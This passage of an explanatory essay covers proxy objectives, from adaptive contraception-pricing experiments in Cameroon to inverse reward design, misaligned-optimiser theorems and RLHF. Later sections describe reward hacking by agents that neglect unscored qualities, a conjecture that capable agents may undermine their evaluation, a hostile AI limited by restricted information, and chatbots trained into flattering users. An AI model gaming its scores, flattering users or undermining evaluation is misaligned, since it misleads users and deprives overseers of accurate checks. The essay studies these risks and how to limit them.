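Many adaptive algorithms address the *multi-armed bandit* problem. In each round, the algorithm picks one option and observes only that option's reward. The goal is to maximize the total reward over all rounds. A popular solution is Thompson sampling, which picks each option with a probability equal to the current probability that it is the best. Once one option is very likely to be the best, almost everyone gets it, and the algorithm learns little more about the runner-up.

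That is a drawback if the purpose is to choose one policy at the end. Kasy and Sautmann (2021), in *Adaptive Treatment Assignment in Experiments for Policy Choice*, proposed *exploration sampling* for this purpose:

1. After each batch of participants, calculate the probability p that each treatment is the best, given the results so far.
2. Multiply each p by 1 − p.
3. Divide each product by the sum of the products. These are the treatments' shares of the next batch.
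4. Repeat until the last batch, then choose the treatment that looks best.

| Treatment | Probability of being best (p) | p(1 − p) | Share under Thompson sampling | Share under exploration sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.090 | 90% | 49% |
| B | 0.08 | 0.074 | 8% | 40% |
| C | 0.02 | 0.020 | 2% | 11% |

No treatment ever gets more than half of the participants, and most of the rest go to its closest rivals.

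*Experiments for policy choice* (Kasy, 2026) reports simulations based on three published experiments. With ten batches, exploration sampling reduced the regret of the final choice by 84% compared with equal shares in an experiment on the price of water disinfectant in Zambia, and by just under 30% in the other two. Even the Zambian reduction was small in absolute terms, from 0.5 percentage points to 0.1. The better final choice meant worse outcomes for participants during the simulated experiment than under Thompson sampling. Their average regret was 7.0 points, compared with 4.2 under Thompson sampling and 17.8 under equal shares.

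In Cameroon the algorithm was to update the share of women assigned to each treatment after about every 100 women, with a minimum share for every treatment. The team's simulations suggested that adapting would hardly improve the final rule, with a predicted pregnancy rate of 11.5% with adaptation and 11.7% without it. Adapting would help the women in the learning phase more, lowering their predicted rate from 13.8% to 12.9%.

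### What the hospital learned

While preparing the adaptive phase, the team ran a simpler trial that randomized 784 women with fixed assignment probabilities. *Can personalized digital counseling improve consumer search for modern contraceptive methods?* (Athey, Bergstrom and colleagues, 2023) reports the share who adopted a long-acting method. The figure for discounts combined with the app's recommendation comes from a World Bank policy note on the same trial.

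| Type of counselling | Full price | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| Client chooses what to discuss | 11% | 28% |
| Nurse suggests the app's top-ranked method | 35% | 34% |
| Client arrived set on a method | 42% | 62% |

At full price, the recommendation tripled take-up. Discounts raised take-up in the standard format but not when the nurse made a recommendation. The difference in the discounts' effect between the two formats has a p-value of 0.086, so it could be due to chance.

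Athey's lecture *Designing & Evaluating Digital Interventions for Social Impact* gives the rule that came out of the adaptive phase. Every group does best with the recommendation. Young or recently pregnant women get long-acting methods free, and everyone else pays half price. The rule is close to the one the researchers wrote down in advance, based on the pilot, which made the methods free for women under 20 and those who had recently given birth but charged everyone else full price. Athey does not say how much the rule improved on the standard service.

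The fixed trial suggests why age matters. According to the World Bank note, only 12.5% of women under 20 took a long-acting method at full price, and a discount added nearly 35 percentage points. Among older women, 34% took one at full price, and a discount added 12 points. But the trial included only about 70 women under 20, so their figures are rough.

### Predicted pregnancies, actual pregnancies and welfare

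Kasy asks whether predicted pregnancies match actual ones, and whether either matches the women's welfare.

The predictions apply the same failure rates to every woman. The most important is the 25% rate for women who leave without one of the four methods. This is the researchers' own estimate, between the usual 18% for condoms and 85% for no contraception. It may be too high for new mothers. Breastfeeding, used correctly as contraception, works about as well as a short-acting method for up to six months after birth, and more than half the women in the fixed trial had given birth in the previous three months. An implant would still protect them later in the year. But if their risk without one is well below 25%, the objective overstates the benefit of free implants for one of the groups that now gets them.

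The predictions also depend on the surrogacy condition that prices and formats affect pregnancy only through the method a woman leaves with. One reassuring sign is that more than 90% of women who adopted a modern method were still using one about four months after counselling (*Quality of Care in Contraceptive Counselling and Client Outcomes*, 2024).

Counting actual pregnancies would be a better test, but this trial is too small to measure the effect on them precisely. In the planning simulations, the standard error of the rule's estimated effect was 4.7 percentage points for actual pregnancies and 1.3 points for predicted ones. The public data set, *A Sequential and Adaptive Experiment* (Athey, Bergstrom and colleagues, 2025), includes answers from the interviews at two and 16 weeks but no record of pregnancies after a year, so other researchers cannot use it to check the predictions.

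Even a perfect count of unwanted pregnancies would omit much of what women care about. In Development Impact's *Can counseling increase the uptake of modern contraceptives?*, Berk Özler, one of the investigators, notes that women can be ambivalent about a pregnancy they did not plan. The objective also omits side effects, so if a woman who is content with the pill switches to an implant that makes her ill, her score improves by six points.

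Kasy (2023), in *Economics and Machine Learning*, gives a more extreme example, in which a government could minimise births through forced sterilisation or maximise employment through forced labour. The hospital, by contrast, let each woman choose her own method, offered free removal of implants and IUDs, and normally told her the prices only after she had made a first choice, so that discounts would not skew the discussion. But these protections came from the researchers and nurses, and the formula does not reward them.

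Kasy's own trial in Jordan, which used short-term formal employment as its proxy, had the same problem. The International Rescue Committee offered 3,770 Syrian refugees and Jordanian jobseekers a small cash grant, information or psychological support, and an algorithm adjusted the offers as results arrived. Caria, Gordon and colleagues (2024) report in *An Adaptive Targeted Field Experiment* that the immediate effects on employment were close to zero. After four months the cash grant had a sizeable effect on the Syrians' employment and earnings, but an algorithm that used only the immediate results would have had no basis for favouring it.

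### Reading welfare from demand

Economists who study taxation usually define a person's welfare by what she would choose. Kasy asks why the designers of the Cameroonian trial did not likewise assume that women were doing the best they could for themselves within their constraints. Under that assumption, the hospital would not need to decide how bad a pregnancy or a side effect is, because each woman's willingness to pay would already reflect both.

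Kasy (2024), in *Adaptive maximization of social welfare*, sets this out for a single yes-or-no purchase. Each person would pay at most v, on a scale from 0 to 1. At a price of x, she buys if v is at least x, and gains v − x. If G(x) is the share of people who buy at price x, social welfare per person is

x · G(x) + λ · ∫ G(x′) dx′, with the integral running from x to 1.

The first term is public revenue, and the integral is the buyers' total gain. Someone with v = 0.8 who pays 0.5 would have bought at every price between 0.5 and 0.8, so she adds 0.3 to the integral. The weight λ is the value of a franc of private gain relative to a franc of revenue.

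Suppose demand is G(x) = 1 − x and λ = 0.5. Revenue is x(1 − x), the private gain is (1 − x)²/2, and welfare is x(1 − x) + (1 − x)²/4.

| Price | Share who buy | Revenue | Private gain | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1/3 | 0.6667 | 0.2222 | 0.2222 | 0.3333 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |

Revenue is highest at a price of 1/2, but welfare is highest at 1/3. Lowering the price from 1/2 to 1/3 reduces revenue by 0.0278 and increases private gain by 0.0972, or 0.0486 after weighting.

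The formula assumes that supplying the good costs nothing. If each implant costs the hospital c, the first term becomes (x − c) · G(x), and charging less than c is worthwhile only if λ is above 1. When the price is below c and λ is below 1, a small price rise increases welfare both by moving money from buyers to the hospital and by reducing sales made at a loss. A subsidy therefore needs further justification, such as that the clients are poor, that other people benefit too, or that women's choices understate what the implant is worth to them.

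The two approaches can lead to different conclusions from the same result. When nurses recommended a method, take-up was about 35% with or without a discount. If the discount truly changes nobody's choice, making the methods free costs the hospital about 1,400 francs per client and prevents no pregnancies, so it is not worthwhile under the trial's objective. In Kasy's formula, the same 1,400 francs counts as a gain to the women, and the transfer is worth making if λ exceeds 1.

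### Charging prices that are never best

In an ordinary bandit problem, the decision-maker observes the reward from the option it picks. A hospital that charges 1/2 observes how many women buy, but not how much more they would have paid. Suppose half of them buy. The private gain is zero if no buyer would have paid more than 1/2, but 0.25 per client if every buyer would have paid 1. To compare welfare at two prices, the hospital has to know demand at the prices in between.

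Suppose λ is 0.5 and nobody's v lies strictly between the four prices below. The hospital knows demand at every price except 1/2, where either 46% or 54% of clients would buy.

| Price | Share who buy | Welfare if 46% buy at 1/2 | Welfare if 54% buy at 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 100% | 0.415 | **0.425** |
| 1/2 | 46% or 54% | 0.338 | 0.378 |
| 3/4 | 44% | 0.383 | 0.383 |
| 1 | 42% | **0.420** | 0.420 |

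The best price is either 1 or 1/4, depending on demand at 1/2. The hospital can find out which is better only by charging some clients 1/2, even though that is a poor price in both cases. Exploration sampling alone would assign no clients to 1/2, because the probability that 1/2 is the best price is zero. To learn demand at 1/2, the hospital would need to guarantee that price a minimum share of clients, as in Cameroon.

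In *Adaptive Maximization of Social Welfare*, Cesa-Bianchi, Colomboni and Kasy (2025) calculate how this affects regret, the total welfare lost over T people compared with charging everyone the best single price. In the worst case, regret grows in proportion to T^(2/3), compared with T^(1/2) for an ordinary bandit with a fixed list of options. Ignoring constants, regret over a million people is 10,000 for the pricing problem and 1,000 for the ordinary bandit.

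The proof that no algorithm can do better uses an example like the one above. Let ε be the loss per person from choosing the wrong one of the two good prices. Detecting a difference of size ε takes roughly 1/ε² observations at the poor price, each with a fixed loss, so the total loss from learning is about 1/ε². The loss from not learning is about εT. The worst case for the designer is an ε of about T^(−1/3), where both losses are T^(2/3). In an ordinary bandit, the designer learns about an option by using it, and each use of an option that is worse by ε adds a loss of only ε. The loss from learning is then 1/ε² × ε = 1/ε, so the worst ε is T^(−1/2) and regret is T^(1/2).

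Their algorithm nearly achieves the T^(2/3) rate, whatever order people arrive in. It estimates demand at each price on a grid, giving more weight to purchases at prices it rarely charges, and adds up the estimates to get welfare. It then charges prices with high estimated welfare most often, but uses a fixed share of its choices to try every price.

The worst case may be rare in practice. If people are drawn at random from a stable population and welfare is a concave function of price, as with G(x) = 1 − x, another algorithm achieves regret of order T^(1/2). A seller who wants only revenue faces an ordinary bandit problem, because the seller observes the revenue at the price charged. With a fixed list of prices, a clinic run for profit may therefore need less experimentation than one run for its clients' benefit.

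### Misinformation, pressure and lack of money

All this assumes that women's choices show what is good for them, but in the hospital's data those choices differed between the two formats. At full price, 11% of women took a long-acting method in one format and 35% in the other, although the methods and prices were the same. The two formats therefore produce different demand curves and different values for the same implant, and the formula gives no way to tell which is right.

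The obvious reply is to trust the choices of the better-informed women. In interviews before the trial, the team found confusion about side effects among both clients and providers. A woman who overestimates those effects may refuse a free implant, and its value to her is then zero in the formula, even if she would have been glad of it. Clients who got a recommendation discussed more methods in depth, which suggests they knew more when they chose. They were also as satisfied with the counselling as the others.

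But Athey and colleagues list other possible explanations, including that clients deferred to a trusted professional. High satisfaction in both formats can't rule this out, since people who defer to a nurse may also be satisfied. The low rate of discontinuation after four months is better evidence, though some side effects or regrets might take longer to appear.

Other people can also influence the choice. The interviews in Cameroon found opposition from husbands and partners, and some providers were reluctant to discuss long-acting methods with teenagers, unmarried women or women without children. A woman may also choose differently in front of others than she would alone. In a Zambian study by Nava Ashraf and colleagues, married women were less likely to use a voucher for contraceptives if they received it in front of their husbands. Privacy was poor at the Yaoundé hospital, where nurses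 often worked side by side or counselled mothers in shared rooms. Clients' answers about privacy averaged only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Willingness to pay also depends on how much money a person has. A student who can afford only 1,000 francs counts for less in the formula than a salaried woman who would pay 4,000, even if the student has far more to lose from a pregnancy. Long-acting methods usually cost less per month of protection than short-acting ones, but clients have to pay the full price upfront. The large effect of discounts on teenagers is better explained by a shortage of cash than by a lack of interest.

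Kasy's framework can give a higher weight λ to people who are poor or young. The trial's objective similarly counted a 15-year-old's pregnancy twice. These weights are judgements about fairness and cannot come from purchase data. They also do not help a woman who refuses a free implant because of a false belief or a partner's threat.

In some of these cases the hospital can improve the conditions under which women choose, by offering accurate information, a private room or payment in instalments. This seems better than correcting the demand curve afterwards, because it helps the women as well as improving the data. But the hospital then needs some idea of what a good choice requires before it can learn anything from the women's choices.

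### Asking women to rank the outcomes

Researchers could also ask each woman to rank the possible results of her visit, then count how often each treatment leads to a result she ranks highly. The app already records whether a client wants more children, when she wants them and how much she minds side effects. It uses these answers to rank methods for her, but they are not part of the objective the trial uses to compare prices and formats.

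Suppose one woman ranks the implant above the pill and another ranks it below. If a treatment moves both women from the pill to the implant, the trial's objective counts two equal improvements, even though the second woman is worse off by her own ranking. The rankings don't show whether the first woman gains more than the second loses, so the researchers would also have to ask about trade-offs, such as how much extra risk of pregnancy a woman would accept to avoid a side effect.

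Stated rankings have some of the same weaknesses as choices. A misinformed woman will rank the implant too low, and one whose husband is listening may not answer honestly. If the answers affected her price, she would also have a reason to exaggerate. The researchers could avoid these problems by asking in private, after counselling and after the app has set the price, and by using the answers only to improve the rule for later clients.

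They could then repeat the questions after a year, when the women know what their method, or going without one, was like. Including women who left with no method would be important, because the existing survey asked about satisfaction only if a woman had adopted a method. It therefore can't show whether those who declined were glad they did.

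## A robot that meets lava: the written reward as evidence of the true one

The researchers in Cameroon could learn about welfare from what women chose or how they ranked the outcomes. A robot's designer provides another kind of evidence when she writes down its reward. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that a robot should treat this reward as a clue to what its designer wants, which may differ from what she wrote.

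In their example, an engineer named Alice builds a robot that travels to a target. She expects it to meet grass and dirt, so her reward favours short routes and penalises grass. The robot later meets lava. Alice would have added a huge penalty for lava if she had thought of it, but the reward she wrote has none, so a robot that follows it literally will drive through lava whenever that is the shortest route. Her true reward corresponds to welfare, and the written reward is the proxy.

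### Inferring the true reward

The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the setting they have in mind. Let r̃ be the written reward and r a candidate for the true one. Let V(r̃, r) be the average amount of r that the robot earns in the training terrain when it pursues r̃. The probability that a designer whose true reward is r would write r̃ is then

P(r̃ | r) = exp(β · V(r̃, r)) / Z(r).

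The number β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z(r) is the sum of exp(β · V) over all the rewards she could have written, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Bayes' rule turns this around:

P(r | r̃) ∝ P(r̃ | r) · P(r),

where P(r) is how likely each candidate was before the robot saw the written reward.

Suppose reaching the target is worth 12 and each square crossed subtracts 1. In the training terrain, the robot can take a four-square route over dirt, worth 8 in total, or a three-square route over grass, worth 9. If Alice minds the grass being damaged, that subtracts another 4, so the grass route is worth 5. She can write a reward that sends the robot over either route, and she writes the one that sends it over the dirt. With β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the robot concludes that she probably minds the grass being damaged.

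| Candidate true reward | Dirt route | Grass route | Chance of writing the "dirt" reward | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minds grass | 8 | 5 | 95% | 78% |
| Does not mind grass | 8 | 9 | 27% | 22% |

Suppose a square of lava might be worth −100, 0 or 100 to Alice, each equally likely at first. The training terrain has no lava, so V is the same in all three cases and each keeps its probability of one third. The reward she wrote gives lava a weight of zero, but any other weight would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the zero is not evidence that lava is harmless.

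### Planning for the worst case

The robot then has to choose a route despite this uncertainty. In the new terrain, it can go straight to the target over two squares of dirt and one of lava, or avoid the lava by crossing six squares of dirt.

| Route | Lava worth −100 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth 100 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | −91 | 9 | 109 | 9 | −91 |
| Around | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

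A robot that maximises the average goes through the lava, because the good and bad possibilities cancel out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of candidate rewards from the probabilities above and choose the route ξ that does best under the least favourable of them:

choose ξ to maximise the minimum of r(ξ) over the sampled r.

This makes the robot avoid the lava. It would also make the robot avoid a pot of gold that Alice had forgotten to mention, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

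The worst case also depends on each candidate reward's zero point. Adding 1,000 to every route's value under one candidate doesn't change which route that candidate favours, but it can change which candidate is the least favourable. The researchers therefore measured every reward relative to a common reference point. In preliminary tests, the robot's typical behaviour in training worked best as the reference. Taking the worst case separately at each step was also more reliable than taking it once for the whole route, because a small sample of candidates may not include a single reward that penalises every dangerous terrain.

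### Lavaland

The researchers tested the method on grid maps called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. They measured how often the robot entered lava.

In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for lava that was never active in training. In another version, it had two sensors that always agreed in training, but on the test maps lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. A robot that followed the written reward literally could mistake lava for the target. The cautious robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed. In both versions, the cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one.

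A harder version had no indicator for lava. The robot saw 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain, and the researchers fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target. Lava produced unfamiliar numbers, so rewards that gave the training terrain the same values could give lava different ones, and the cautious robot again tended to avoid it. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no label for lava, so it sometimes labelled lava as the target.

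These results depend on the robot knowing what the training terrain was like and on at least one candidate reward being close to the true one. The paper considers only rewards that are weighted sums of features. If the features were the colour values of each square, probably no such sum would come close to what Alice wants. The method also assumes that designers' mistakes are random, but a real designer may have systematic blind spots. The Lavaland experiment did not test the assumption about how people write rewards, because no human designers took part.

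Two later papers added questions for the designer, the next step recommended in the original paper. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the robot chooses questions that narrow down the true reward, and in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), it repeats this as it meets new sets of environments. Chatbot developers instead learned rewards from people's ratings. Inverse reward design is now mainly of historical interest as a method, but its central point also applies to learned rewards, because a reward model is most reliable in situations like those it was trained on.

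### Rewards that omit something valuable

Lava is a rare hazard. A reward can also omit something that the optimiser affects all the time, such as the condition of the building in which a delivery robot works. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove what happens in this case under four conditions:

- Welfare rises continuously with each of several attributes of the world.
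- The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a floor below which it cannot go.
- The reward rises with the attributes it includes, omits at least one, and never changes.
- The optimiser eventually earns as much reward as the resources allow.

If the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the reward ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a rewarded attribute, and get a higher reward, so the state would not be final.

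How much this harms welfare depends on the floor. Let S be the robot's deliveries, which the designer rewards, and M the condition of the building, which she doesn't reward. Welfare is S + M, and the resource limit is 2^S + 2^M ≤ 20, as in Neth's example of happiness and beauty. The robot starts at S = 3 and M = 3, so welfare starts at 6.

| Floor under M | Final S | Final welfare |
|---|---|---|
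| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −2 | 4.30 | 2.30 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |

When the floor is lowered from 0 to −10, the robot gives up the building even though it gains almost no deliveries by doing so. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem generalises this result. For any level of welfare, however low, final welfare will be at or below that level if the floor under an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds if and only if the feasible states above any given level of welfare form a *compact* (here, closed and bounded) set. Roughly, pushing any attribute far enough in either direction must become either impossible or bad.

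One of the two remedies they propose is to stop the robot from changing the omitted attributes. With M fixed at 3, S can rise only to 3.58, and every increase in reward also increases welfare. Stopping these changes is hard because it means holding constant a long list of things that nobody has written down.

The other remedy is to keep changing the reward. The designer calculates each attribute's *sensitivity*, the extra welfare it brings per unit of resources, and rewards the attributes with the highest sensitivity. Suppose the robot starts at S = 2 and M = 4, which uses all the resources. S has a sensitivity of 0.36 and M has 0.09, so she rewards deliveries. Welfare rises from 6 to a peak of 6.64 when S reaches 3.32, but falls back to 6 by the time S reaches 4, so she has to intervene before then.

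This works only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with how often she updates the reward, and never damages the building without gaining deliveries in return. If it might cause such damage, the only way to rule out a loss is to switch it off immediately. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state if welfare has diminishing returns and resource costs do not.

### When maximising a proxy does harm

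Neth objects that updating the reward in this way requires the designer to measure every attribute and its effect on welfare, and if she could do that, she would hardly need a proxy. He suggests a less demanding rule: maximise the best available proxy and stop when things get worse. The designer then needs to know only whether welfare is rising or falling, though a platform doesn't know even that about its users' wellbeing after a two-week test.

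He also argues that compactness is the wrong condition. It excludes every welfare function that has a lowest possible value, yet maximising a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Where compactness holds, the theorem describes what would happen if the floor were low enough, and it may not be.

His replacement is a condition he calls *Actual Balance*, which holds when some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. If M has a floor of zero, the delivery robot meets this condition when it starts at S = 3 and M = 3, but not when it starts at S = 2 and M = 2, where maximising deliveries raises welfare slightly.

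Actual Balance is easier to apply than compactness because it requires only a ranking of states. For example, a university department that rewards publication counts can ask whether it would prefer today's research to any number of papers of the lowest possible significance. But the condition doesn't show how soon the harm arrives, which a designer who plans to stop early needs to know.

### What behaviour can and cannot reveal

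If a complete reward is too hard to write, a designer might learn it by watching what people do. Kasy argues that this cannot recover the unmeasured parts of welfare. The argument grew out of a project with the computer scientist Rediet Abebe, which *The social impact of algorithmic decision making* (Kasy, 2020) listed as work in progress. The project also drew on the multitask model and surrogate outcomes.

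One of Kasy's examples is an employment agency whose algorithm matches jobseekers to vacancies and maximises the share of matches that end in employment. Suppose a job's value to a worker is

Y = a · (pay) − b · (commute) + M,

where M is how well the job uses her skills, which the agency does not record. By watching which jobs people accept, the algorithm can learn how they weigh pay against commuting. It cannot learn which vacancies have a high M, because nothing in its data distinguishes them. If the agency also penalises people for refusing offers, the algorithm may keep placing them in jobs for which they are overqualified. A better optimiser would find more of these placements, which is why Kasy would hold back powerful optimisers in some settings.

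One reply is that the algorithm only has to be uncertain about the missing part of welfare and act cautiously, without identifying what is missing. If a worker refuses a well-paid job near her home, something else must matter to her, even if we can't tell what from the data. *Active Inverse Reward Design* notes that the candidates for the true reward can include rewards that the designer could not have written. The harder version of Lavaland supports this reply, because the robot avoided lava without having any indicator for it.

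The robot succeeded there because lava looked unfamiliar. It would have had no reason for doubt if lava had produced the same 50 numbers as dirt, or if the harm had already been present in training. Suppose its wheels crush insects living in the dirt, and Alice cares about insects but hasn't noticed. Under this method, the robot treats her reward as evidence that driving over dirt is fine, and the more skilled it assumes she is, the more confident it becomes.

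Caution has a different problem at the employment agency. Every placement might waste someone's skills, so planning for the worst case rules out almost every change to how the agency already works, which in practice is close to Kasy's advice not to deploy the algorithm. The reply therefore seems right for rare hazards that look new, but much weaker for unrecorded effects that accompany everything an algorithm does.

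Kasy also objects that the person who sets the objective may not share the interests of the people it affects. A social network that maximises advertising clicks may be doing exactly what its owner wants. Inferring the designer's true reward would then make the algorithm serve the owner better, which may not help the users.

### Filling the gaps with norms

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that society can provide information about the true reward, in addition to the designer's reward and individual behaviour. Suppose a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room, and someone later puts a vase in its path. The reward includes no penalty for breaking the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker whose contract also omits vases walks around it, because courts, employers and other people would hold her responsible for the damage. Her contract has *implied terms*, which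 come from the society around it.

They propose building systems that can predict which actions a community would condemn and count that condemnation as a cost. A fixed list of rules would not be enough, because breaking the vase may be right if the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment, and wrong again if the patients regard the vase as sacred. In 2018 this was a research agenda. Language models have since made the prediction much easier in ordinary cases, but a system that predicts disapproval correctly may still base its actions on something else.

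Norms address part of Kasy's argument. They can supply a value the designer omitted, such as that of the vase, provided the robot can see what is at stake. The employment agency can't learn from them which jobs would waste a worker's skills. But some norms govern how to act when the consequences are unknown. Even without measuring M, the agency could follow a rule against penalising people who refuse a job, and their refusals would then be more informative.

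Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also suggest adding broader measures to a narrow reward. The economic parallel is selling a firm to the person who runs it, who then bears all the consequences of her decisions. They discuss the Google system that labelled Black people as gorillas. A social network could reward its photo-tagging algorithm for avoiding bad publicity as well as for accurate tags, since bad publicity might reflect offence that an accuracy score misses. However, publicity reflects only the harms that people notice and complain about.

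### Two theories from 2026

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a reward must convey about its designer's wishes to be safe when a very capable optimiser pursues it. The reward depends only on outcomes, and the designer fixes it before the optimiser learns about its environment. They call a result catastrophic if it is worse than a threshold, set no higher than what the best policy chosen in complete ignorance would achieve. An untrained robot that falls over and lies still is useless but safe, whereas a highly capable robot with a random goal may rearrange the world to achieve it.

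Let v be the threshold for safety, on a scale where the best outcome is 1. Let ε be roughly the true reward that results from optimising a goal chosen without any knowledge of the designer's wishes. Let p be the average chance that a capable optimiser could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, for whichever outcome is easiest. A safe reward must then contain at least

(1/p) · [v · log₂(v/ε) + (1 − v) · log₂((1 − v)/(1 − ε))]

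bits of information about what the designer wants. The factor 1/p arises because any given good outcome may turn out to be unattainable, so the reward has to identify many alternatives.

With v = 0.5, ε = 0.001 and p = one in a million, the bracket is about 4 and the requirement is about four million bits, or half a megabyte, which a designer could easily supply. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome for an agent that maintains a company's software might take terabytes, and that the reward might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

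The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Real preferences don't fit this assumption, since a wish that nobody should die covers an enormous number of outcomes. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes with the same value, but the groups must still be independent. Marklund and colleagues argue that a group of similar outcomes may be no easier to reach than a single one. This seems doubtful for broad groups. If an optimiser could reach some group half the time, the requirement in the example would fall to eight bits.

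The third theorem concerns weaker optimisers. However little information a reward may contain, some such reward, optimised with some limited strength, will do better than the best uninformed policy, as long as the policies that seem equally good to an uninformed designer differ in true value. This result resembles the weak bonus in the multitask model. The theorem proves that a useful strength exists but does not give the designer a way to find it.

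Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI agents directly. An agent divides limited effort among several qualities of its work, such as accuracy and clarity, and its evaluators score only some of them. The weight it puts on each quality is a mixture:

- for a scored quality, λ · (its weight in the score) + (1 − λ) · (its true weight)
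- for an unscored quality, (1 − λ) · (its true weight).

Here λ measures how much the score, rather than the designer's real aims, drives the agent. If λ is above zero and at least one quality goes unscored, the agent puts too little effort into the unscored qualities and welfare falls short of the maximum. We can also predict which qualities an agent will overdo by comparing the score's weights with the true ones. For example, if raters reward agreeable answers more than the designer would, the agent will flatter.

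Their second result is that evaluation covers a smaller share of the qualities that need checking as agents get more tools, because pairs of tools can interact in ways that need separate checks. If each tool adds one quality to check and a tenth of pairs add another, ten tools create about 15 qualities and 100 tools create 595. An evaluator that checks one quality per tool covers 69% of them with ten tools and 17% with 100.

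Wang and Huang infer that reward hacking gets worse without limit, but this doesn't follow. Suppose λ is 0.5, every quality matters equally, each scored quality has its correct weight in the score, and quality rises with the square root of effort. The table shows the welfare lost compared with the best use of the same effort.

| Share of qualities scored | Welfare lost |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
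| 33% | 5.7% |
| 10% | 3.5% |
| 1% | 0.5% |

The loss is greatest when evaluators score a third of the qualities, and it almost disappears when they score very few, because the agent then has little to gain from the score and spreads its effort almost as the designer would wish. This depends on the optimistic assumption that half of the agent's motivation matches the designer's real aims. Wang and Huang also conjecture, but have not proved, that sufficiently capable agents will start to undermine the evaluation itself, which could be much more harmful.

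### Choosing the reward's terms or limiting discretion

A designer who accepts an imperfect reward can still choose its terms carefully. Shi and Knox do this with a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which. Suppose a delivery robot needs a charged battery to make deliveries, and only the deliveries matter to people. The graph is battery → deliveries → welfare. If the reward includes both battery charge and deliveries, the robot may stay at the charger. Charge affects welfare only through deliveries, so a designer who can measure deliveries should leave charge out.

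A correlation can break down as optimisation gets stronger, so *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem* recommends causal models that include feedback, such as the feedback between a steam engine and the governor that regulates its speed. But a causal model contains only what its designer thought of, so Alice's would not have included lava.

Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, study limits on what an AI can do rather than the design of its reward. In their model, an AI decides which patients to treat. Each treatment is worth 1 if it helps the patient and −1 if it harms them. The designer does not know whether the AI shares her aim or is trying to do as much harm as possible. She can fix the share of patients it treats and restrict its information so that it cannot identify too precisely who would benefit or be harmed.

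Suppose 16 of 36 patients would benefit, and the designer gives the worst case a weight of 5/8 and the best case 3/8.

| Policy | Patients treated | Best case | Worst case | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI with full information | 16 | +16 | −16 | −4 |
| AI with restricted information | 6 | +6 | −2 | +1 |

With full information, a hostile AI can pick 16 patients who would all be harmed. Under the restriction in the last row, the AI may see evidence that a patient is certain to benefit, but no evidence that puts her chance of benefiting below one third. A hostile AI that treats six patients must therefore help at least two of them on average, while a friendly one can still help all six.

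The best restriction is one-sided in this way whenever most patients in a group would not benefit. When most would, the designer limits evidence of benefit instead. She should also rely on the AI first in groups where the chance of benefit is close to one half. Suppose the chance is 4/9 for young adults, 7/10 for the middle-aged and 1/10 for people over 75. A designer who becomes more worried about the worst case should then withdraw the AI from the oldest group first and from young adults last.

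These limits protect against an AI with any objective, including one that no causal graph would have revealed. But the designer has to know what share of patients in each group benefit, and she must be able to construct information with exactly the right limits. She can know those shares only if somebody has already measured welfare, at least on average. A hospital may have such measurements from earlier trials, so the method suits cases where the outcome is known but the agent is not trusted. The employment agency has no record of how well its past placements used people's skills, so it would have to start by asking the people it placed.

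## Chatbots trained on the approval of raters and users

Chatbot developers do ask users what they think of a reply, but usually right after it appears. At that point, a user who asked for advice about her marriage can say whether she likes the advice but doesn't yet know whether it helped.

### From pairwise ratings to a reward

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it on human judgements, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. From these choices the developers fit a *reward model*, a second network that gives any reply a score, r̂. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that a rater prefers reply A to reply B with probability

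1 / (1 + exp(−(r̂(A) − r̂(B)))).

Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If three-quarters of raters prefer A, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln 3, or about 1.1.

The developers then train the chatbot to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting away from its original behaviour. It maximises

average r̂ − λ · KL.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far training has moved the chatbot from its original behavior. It is the logarithm of the ratio of a reply's new probability to its original probability, averaged over the replies the trained chatbot gives. The expected estimated reward minus λ times the KL divergence is highest when each reply's original probability is multiplied by exp(r̂/λ), where r̂ is the reply's estimated reward, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

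Suppose users ask a chatbot for comments on their business plans. Before it is trained on raters' approval, the chatbot flatters users half the time and is frank the other half, and three-quarters of raters prefer the flattery.

| Penalty (λ) | Share of flattering replies | KL |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 75% | 0.13 |
| 1/2 | 90% | 0.37 |
| 1/4 | 99% | 0.63 |

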